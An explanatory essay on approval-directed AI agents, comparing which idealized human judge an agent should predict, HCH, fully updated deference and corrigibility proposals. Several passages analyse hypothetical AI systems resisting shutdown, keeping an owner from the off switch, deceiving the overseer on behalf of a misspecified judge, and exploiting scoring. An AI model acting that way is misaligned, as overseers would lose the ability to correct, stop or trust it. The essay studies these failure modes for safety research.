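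In *inoculation prompting*, developers explicitly tell the model during training to exploit the scoring. A model that does so is following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to defy them. Redwood considers this promising, but the method relies on the model behaving differently once the instruction is gone. Redwood therefore suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the instruction, only on tasks where developers are as confident as possible in their own judgement.

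## Whose approval: the overseer today or an idealized judge

Ratings are a good guide only where the rater can trust his own judgement, and Hugh can't trust his once Arthur knows much more than he does. A common remedy is to have Arthur predict the ratings of a better judge, such as Hugh with more time, more information or capable helpers. This judge can recognize better plans, but he will sometimes disagree with the real Hugh, and Arthur will then follow the judge.

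### Five possible judges

The standards that Christiano and others have considered range from the person in the room to someone who may never have existed.

| Whose rating Arthur predicts | Can anyone check the prediction? | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | Yes, by asking him | He misjudges whatever he doesn't understand |
| Hugh after a few hours at his desk | Yes, in a small sample of cases | A few hours aren't enough for difficult plans |
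| Hugh with AI assistants | Yes, in a small sample of cases | The assistants may mislead him |
| Hugh after very long reflection | No | He may come to care about different things |
| An exemplar whom Arthur imagines | No | The exemplar's opinions may be Arthur's invention |

Christiano's 2014 question to a language system was what Hugh would say after a few hours. He explained in the original essay on Arbital that a short period is easier to predict than a long one and leaves less time for completely unexpected lines of thought. He suspected that specifying "a few hours of sitting at my desk under completely normal conditions" could make the standard even safer.

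Christiano had earlier tried the opposite approach. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) precisely defined a goal in terms of what a person would conclude after an enormous amount of thought. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano didn't consider his definition an adequate solution, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that an AI could pursue without limits and without obviously terrible results. Two years later he called the imagined process of reflection "truly outlandish".

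### Judging actions and judging futures

Christiano moved to a more modest judge because he had changed what the judge has to evaluate. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the version for whole futures:

U(*w*) = the rating a person would give the world *w* after reflecting on it under ideal conditions.

To apply this definition, the judge may have to compare civilizations as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Christiano thought the judge would need to know more than humanity does now and to settle every open question about what kind of society people want. An approval-directed agent instead uses V(*a*), the judge's opinion of a single action.

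His example of the two boxes shows why V asks for less. One box contains a diamond, and Arthur may open only one. Suppose Arthur's evidence makes box A 70% likely to hold it. Three judges could guide the choice:

| Judge | Expected rating of opening A | Expected rating of opening B | Arthur opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has looked inside both boxes | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
| Has the same evidence as Arthur | 0.7 | 0.3 | A |
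| Has heard only a rumour that favours B | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |

The judge who has looked inside would give the right box a 1 and the other a 0. Arthur doesn't know which box is right, so it expects a 70% chance that he would give box A a 1. This judge's extra knowledge doesn't change Arthur's choice. The judge who has heard the rumour knows less than Arthur and leads it to the wrong box.

In his follow-up essay on Arbital, Christiano concluded that a judge of actions has to know everything the AI system knows and nothing more. People can actually do that much reflection and use the results as training data, which is a large practical benefit.

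The example is simpler than most decisions because opening the wrong box is equally bad whichever box it is, so a judge can know more than Arthur without causing harm. In the bridge example, a well-informed Hugh caused harm because his ratings didn't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

The example also leaves out disagreements about values, since everyone wants the diamond. Suppose Hugh doesn't object today to a cheap supplier that treats animals badly, but Arthur can predict that he would after years of reading moral philosophy. The present Hugh and the later Hugh may agree on every fact about the supplier and still rate the purchase differently, and the argument from the boxes doesn't show which of them Arthur should follow.

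The standard of "everything the AI system knows" is also hard to meet, and it gets harder as Arthur learns more. Hugh may need only an afternoon to learn what a modest question-answering system knows, but he would need years or a great deal of help if the system had read most of the world's scientific papers.

### Strengthening Hugh and Arthur together

Christiano planned to give Hugh that help in stages. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, he observed that a weak judge who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself. That agent can then help the judge oversee a better one.

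Arthur proposes an action, and with some small probability the system asks Hugh to rate it. Before rating it, Hugh may ask Arthur questions. Arthur also chooses its answers by predicted approval, and Hugh may ask for Arthur's help in rating them. At first Arthur is not much help, so Hugh's ratings are little better than his unaided opinion. Arthur improves as it learns from the ratings, and its better help then lets Hugh give better ratings.

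Christiano thought this would lead to a good result as long as the early overseers approve of moving to stronger ones and can recognize a real improvement. The second condition is harder to meet, because Hugh would already need much of the judgement he hopes to gain to reliably tell a wiser judge from one who only seems wiser.

The ideal behind the plan is called *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which is also the title of the 2016 essay in which Christiano defined it. In the essay, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", and admitted that it had plenty of problems. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained the motive on the podcast AXRP (2021),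 saying that one model of a good answer is what a person would say with more thought and resources.

The copies of Hugh can make progress only if they divide the work. If each one passes the question on unchanged, no one ever answers it. One reader gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh can't prove. He sees that it would follow from three simpler results and gives each to a copy. Each copy either proves its result directly or divides it again, then returns the proof to whoever asked for it.

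Another reader asked what such a group could do if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels. That comes to about 1.1 billion people, or three million years of work. Christiano guessed that the group could start without knowing calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if its members could refer to material without having to read it all. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Since nobody in the tree has longer than that, it works only for problems that people can divide into pieces small enough for one person to learn and handle in a day.

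An endless tree may not have a single answer either. Suppose there is a sentence so persuasive that anyone who receives it from the machine repeats it. Then "the machine always returns this sentence" fits the definition of HCH as well as any sensible answer does. Arthur's self-fulfilling forecasts about whether Hugh will be hacked have the same problem. Christiano agreed that designers would have to rule such solutions out. A tree with a fixed number of levels avoids the ambiguity because the people at the bottom have no machine to consult. A persuasive sentence could still arise at one level and spread upwards, though.

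A more serious problem arises when the assistants are approval-directed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two ways of training them. If each new assistant learns to imitate a person with access to the previous assistant, perfect training would produce HCH, a tree entirely of people. If each assistant instead learns to win the person's approval, the tree alternates between people and approval-maximizing models, and every model has an incentive to fool the person it advises. Hugh's improved judgement would then depend on advice that training had selected for pleasing him.

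Hubinger saw an advantage as well, because these models could offer ideas that no person would have had. He noted that designers could recover HCH by scoring each answer on how close it came to what the person would have done before seeing it. But that turns approval back into imitation and gives up the advantage.

Experiments offer some support for the idea that an unreliable assistant can still improve a person's judgement. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022), people answered difficult questions with the help of a language model that often made mistakes. They did better than either they or the model did alone. The researchers could tell because they already knew the right answers, but Hugh won't know the right answer when he rates a plan he can't understand.

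The hope of improving in stages is still current. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first AI systems that people rely on work to improve their own alignment and wisdom. These systems only have to be good enough to improve. Redwood imagines that they would remain open to correction by some group of people, so the improved judge would not be in sole charge.

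### What long reflection does to a judge

In HCH, each Hugh stays close to ordinary life because none of them thinks for very long. But Christiano worried that thousands of years of reflection might change what a single Hugh cares about. Hugh might lose interest in the real world, or become convinced that he is living in a simulation. Even knowing that he exists only in a thought experiment might affect his answers.

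Philosophers argued about idealized judges long before AI researchers did. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. An impartial observer has no special concern for Hugh, so if the observer approved of deceiving Hugh for the benefit of others, an Arthur that followed this standard would deceive him.

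Peter Railton's 1986 theory of a person's good stays closer to the individual. In one example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill far from home and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. This *ideal advisor* isn't thirsty and wants no drink for himself. Lonnie's good depends on what the advisor would want the real Lonnie to want, given Lonnie's actual situation.

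Railton's version of the question, which asks what an all-knowing Hugh would want for the real Hugh, would suit Arthur. If Arthur instead asked what an all-knowing Hugh would do in Hugh's place, he could wrongly skip a second medical opinion, because an all-knowing Hugh has no use for one.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that any advisor could be well enough informed. To compare the lives a person could lead, the advisor has to know what living each one is like. A description may not convey this, and living through one life affects how the next one feels. Someone who has tried a hundred ways of life can't experience an Amish upbringing the way someone who has known nothing else does. The advisor could forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but Sobel saw no reason to expect the advisor to reach a single stable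 opinion.

Sobel also feared that the advisor might come to see the real person much as we see someone with severe brain damage, and conclude that such a limited life isn't worth living. In that case, Arthur would be following the advice of a judge who looks down on the person being advised.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. How a fact affects people depends on their character, so a person who could take in all these lives would need a very different character from Lonnie's or Hugh's. This leaves unclear why that person's wishes should have any authority over Hugh. Rosati later suggested that the real person must be willing to accept the results of the imagined conditions as a reason. This suggests that a designer ask Hugh which judge he would be willing to follow.

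These objections are serious for a judge who reflects for a very long time. If the order in which he meets new arguments affects where he ends up, then "Hugh's rating after reflection" doesn't refer to a single number. Even ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Arthur could average the ratings across orders, or act only when nearly all orders lead to the same rating, but the definition doesn't specify which.

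These problems matter much less when the overseer deliberates for only a few hours. Hugh can decide whether an assistant should send an email without comparing all the lives he might have led. A smaller version of the problem arises when a user asks whether to change religion or have a child, because the choice will affect the standards she later uses to judge it.

### A judge who isn't Hugh

Designers might also specify the wrong person by accident. Christiano pointed out that Arthur could then have a reason to deceive the real Hugh. Suppose the definition of "Hugh" picks out a stranger with his own plans. If Arthur behaves oddly, Hugh will notice the mistake and correct it, and the stranger will lose his influence. The stranger understands this, so he approves of actions that look reasonable to Hugh until it is too late to correct the mistake. Arthur deceives Hugh because the stranger would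 rate deception highly, even though Arthur gains nothing from Hugh's opinion.

Christiano didn't think this was a big problem. He thought a failed attempt to specify Hugh would probably produce nonsense rather than a different, equally intelligent person. He listed some exceptions that he considered obscure, mostly for an Arthur that learns approval from examples. One was the outsider who enters ratings in Hugh's place. Arthur might also come to believe it was in a simulation run by somebody who wanted to influence its behaviour, and then try to predict that person's ratings. Finally, the simplest explanation of Hugh's past ratings might be a program that imitates Hugh for now to influence Arthur later.

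The predicted judge looks somewhat more likely to be a coherent stranger today than in 2014, because a language model predicting "a wise version of Hugh" can easily produce a consistent character who isn't Hugh. The Hugh who has reflected for thousands of years might also be a stranger. If his priorities have changed, he knows that the real Hugh would object to them, and he may approve of hiding things from Hugh.

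The furthest judge in the table is an exemplar who exists only in the agent's imagination, as in Byrnes's account of pride. In the 2026 discussion of that essay, the reader who saw no feedback to correct the imagined judge also couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. The reader thought people in those fields mostly want approval from living people.

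Byrnes replied that it was enough for his purpose that a few people sometimes act on such a self-image. The reader's further doubt seems harder to answer. Decent people may be decent partly because their intelligence is limited, and if designers made an AI safe by limiting its intelligence, somebody would copy the design and remove the limit.

Another reader suggested rewarding the AI when the simulated person understands its explanations well enough to repeat the experiments. Experiments would then provide some check on the simulated person's judgment, at least in science. This wouldn't help with questions of conduct, where no experiment shows what the exemplar would have said. A living overseer like Hugh, by contrast, can tell Arthur that it has misunderstood him.

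### Hugh tells Arthur to stop

The choice of judge matters most when the real Hugh and the idealized one disagree about whether Arthur should keep running. Suppose Arthur is halfway through reorganizing a hospital's records when Hugh orders it to shut down. Arthur is convinced that stopping now will leave the records in a mess. The ratings might be as follows:

| Judge | Shut down | Carry on | Arthur's choice |
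|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh now | 0.9 | 0.1 | Shuts down |
| Hugh after a few hours with Arthur's evidence | 0.7 | 0.5 | Shuts down |
| Hugh after very long reflection | 0.3 | 0.9 | Carries on |

After a few hours, Hugh accepts that Arthur has a point about the records, but he still wants a system that stops when he tells it to. The Hugh of the distant future thinks that his younger self made a mistake and that the patients matter more.

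In the last row, Arthur disobeys without caring about its own survival or any later rating. If the judge would also approve of keeping Hugh away from the switch, Arthur has a reason to do that. The fourth premise of the case for approval-directed agents doesn't cover this possibility, because it assumes that the person supplying the rating objects to controlling Hugh.

Christiano expected approval to produce *corrigibility*, a readiness to accept correction and shutdown, almost automatically. In an extreme example he took from Yudkowsky, an AI considers taking the user's brain apart to learn everything it can about the user's values. The AI doesn't need great intelligence to predict that the user wouldn't approve. Likewise, if Hugh has strongly instructed Arthur to turn off, Arthur can predict that Hugh would approve of it doing so.

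Christiano allowed that a user might, on reflection, approve of disobedience in an extreme case, if the AI had good enough information and the matter was urgent enough. He regarded this as the intended behaviour, because the judge would take into account how much the AI really knew.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that last point. Suppose carrying on gains 1 if Arthur is right and loses 30 if Arthur is wrong, compared with shutting down. If *p* is the chance that Arthur is right, carrying on is better only when

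*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0,

which means when *p* is above about 97%. An Arthur that is right 95% of the time in such cases should stop. But if it believes that it is right 99% of the time, it will predict that a well-informed judge would want it to continue. Arthur makes the prediction, so its overconfidence affects its picture of the judge who is supposed to guard against overconfidence.

Christiano thought there was a related unanswered question about "responsible self-doubt", meaning how a reasoner can recognize that its reasoning may be flawed and act cautiously as a result. Approval-direction leaves this question to the overseer. A real overseer can answer it by giving an order, but an imagined one can only be as cautious as Arthur expects him to be.

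### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed an objection that explains why idealization and shutdown conflict. The objection is to a different design, in which an AI tries to satisfy people's preferences while knowing it is unsure of them.

Uncertainty does give such an AI a reason to defer. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first and Alice refuses whenever the value is negative, she has a 60% chance of accepting, and the bookings she accepts are worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected value of 18.

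The benefit of asking Alice disappears as the assistant learns, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to her. Suppose it has narrowed the booking's value to between 5 and 15. Booking at once is still worth 10 on average. Asking is also worth 10 if Alice never makes a mistake, but only 9 if she wrongly refuses one good booking in ten.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* shows that the prospect of learning can cause trouble even earlier. Imagine a robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants vegetables, flowers or a lawn. It begins to plant vegetables and sees her walk towards the off switch. It infers that she doesn't want vegetables, and considers flowers and a lawn equally likely. With invented scores for how well each plan would satisfy her, its options are:

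| Option | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Plant half flowers and half lawn | 0.5 |
| Shut down and let her do the garden | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out what she wants, then do it | 0.95 |

If the robot considers only the first two options, it shuts down willingly. The third option is better by the robot's own standard, so a robot that thinks of it has a reason to keep her from the switch.

This matters more because the robot might reach the wrong conclusion. It can learn only within the possibilities its designers gave it. If she wants a patio and the robot considers only plants, it will never learn this, however long it watches her. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI has reason to find out the colour because it is unsure of it, but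 it is already certain that it should make paperclips.

Designers might try to make the AI believe that it can't learn any more from watching people. But the AI deferred to people because it thought their choices would serve the true goal, and it would then have no reason to think so. To keep deferring, it would have to believe that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has allowed for the evidence that its reasoning goes wrong. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus, in which an excellent predictor has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose.

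Some researchers think the objection is too demanding. They see little harm in an AI no longer accepting corrections once it has correctly worked out what people want. The disagreement is mainly about whether designers can give the AI a set of hypotheses about what people want that includes the true one. People who doubt that designers can do this want the off switch to keep working even after the AI has reached its final conclusions, because those conclusions may be wrong.

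How strongly the objection applies to Arthur depends on whose approval it follows. If it follows the approval of Hugh as he is today, Hugh's order to stop largely settles what he would approve of, and the order stays relevant however much Arthur learns. If it follows the approval of a distant, idealized Hugh, the order is only evidence of what that Hugh would approve of. Arthur may have better evidence, and once it can predict the idealized Hugh without the real Hugh's help, it learns nothing more from the real Hugh's orders.

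Approval-direction removes one reason to resist shutdown. The robot resists so that it can do better later, whereas Arthur gives no weight to later ratings. But an idealized judge who thinks about the long run may approve of resisting for the same reason the robot had.

### Ways to keep the real Hugh in charge

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano in effect replied that an agent following the overseer's short-term preferences turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers it to turn off. The agent doesn't treat the button as evidence about a hidden goal, and its compliance doesn't depend on a delicate balance of incentives. An agent that shares the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values is much more fragile, since a slight difference in values could make the two opponents.

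He argued that even a rough understanding of people is enough to predict that they want a robot to stop when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. He also thought it is easier to recognize from a description of a plan whether somebody is being misled than to invent a clever deception. This seems right for crude cases, but a plan can also mislead by leaving something out, and then the judge has to know what is missing.

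The reply works for a judge who is close to the real Hugh. But Christiano's definition of V refers to the overseer's opinion "upon reflection", and the more reflection it includes, the weaker the reply becomes. One possible compromise is to use an assisted or reflective Hugh as the judge for ordinary decisions and the present Hugh for decisions that affect his control over Arthur. The two kinds of decision would be hard to separate, since almost any large project makes Arthur a little harder to switch off.

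Other researchers have tried to build deference into the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes an agent's reward so that the agent loses nothing by accepting an update. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 10 if it keeps its present goal, but only 4, by that goal's standard, if it lets its developers change that goal. It would normally give up as much as 6 to prevent the change. Under the transformation, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent the update without giving anything up, and it receives that amount, 10, when it accepts the update. Resisting therefore can't bring it more reward, and any effort it spends on resisting leaves it with less.

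The method obtains these predictions myopically, and a modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents that the first agent creates. In two grid worlds, agents learned such goals and behaved as intended. Grid-world agents are much simpler than a system that can argue with its developers, but the design has the advantage of not depending on what an imagined judge thinks about shutdown.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks the agent's objectives instead. Deference comes first, then keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and, last, doing the task. The weights differ so much that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proved that this ranking produces the desired behaviour in a formal version of the shutdown problem, even when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In the hospital example,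 such an agent would stop and leave the records in a mess. Its designers have to accept outcomes like this whenever a person gives a mistaken order.

### Who decides whether Arthur changes

A goal-directed agent tends to preserve its goal, but Arthur has no such built-in tendency. Arthur treats rewriting its own decision procedure like any other action, and does it only if it predicts that Hugh would rate the change highly. Christiano concluded that an approval-directed agent inherits its stability or instability from its overseer.

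Hugh may also approve of changes to the overseer's role, such as giving Arthur a better-informed overseer, adding a committee, or ending the arrangement. Christiano saw this as an advantage over designs that make a mistake permanent. The overseer would change over time, but he expected the overseer's values to remain stable.

One reader of the essay worried that a manipulator who wants to control Arthur might only have to persuade Hugh once to hand over the role of overseer, whereas influencing every rating Hugh gives would be hard. The reader suggested requiring an outside observer to approve any change of overseer, but conceded that a manipulator could deceive several observers too.

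Christiano also hoped that small errors would shrink as AI systems help design their successors. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of Hugh's preferences still knows that Hugh would like the next agent to have a more accurate one. Suppose each new generation adds 1 unit of error. If agents pass on all the error they inherit, the total after 20 generations is 20 units. If each generation also removes half of the error it inherited, the total never exceeds 2 units. He compared the first case to walking along a balance beam and the second to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

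The correction works only while the error is small enough for the agent to still want correction. Yudkowsky worried that a system might seem corrigible while less capable than people, then reinterpret the same principle in an extreme way when it became more intelligent. He therefore wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. Christiano expected corrigibility to be part of how the agent reasons, not a rule that it would stop to reconsider. But he agreed that an agent that learns corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations, and put the chance that a clean concept of corrigibility exists at about 50%.

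Sharing the overseer's role between people raises another problem. In the discussion of *Corrigibility*, readers considered an AI that enforces a treaty between two parties. It can't accept correction from either party, since the first to regret the treaty would switch it off. It could answer to a court, but somebody would have to design that court and decide whose judgement the court represents.

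The choice of judge also affects how easily people can reverse that choice. If Arthur does what he predicts Hugh would approve of today, Hugh can choose a different standard tomorrow. But if Arthur does what he predicts Hugh would approve of after ten thousand years of reflection, the real Hugh can change the standard only if Arthur predicts that the idealized Hugh would approve of the change.
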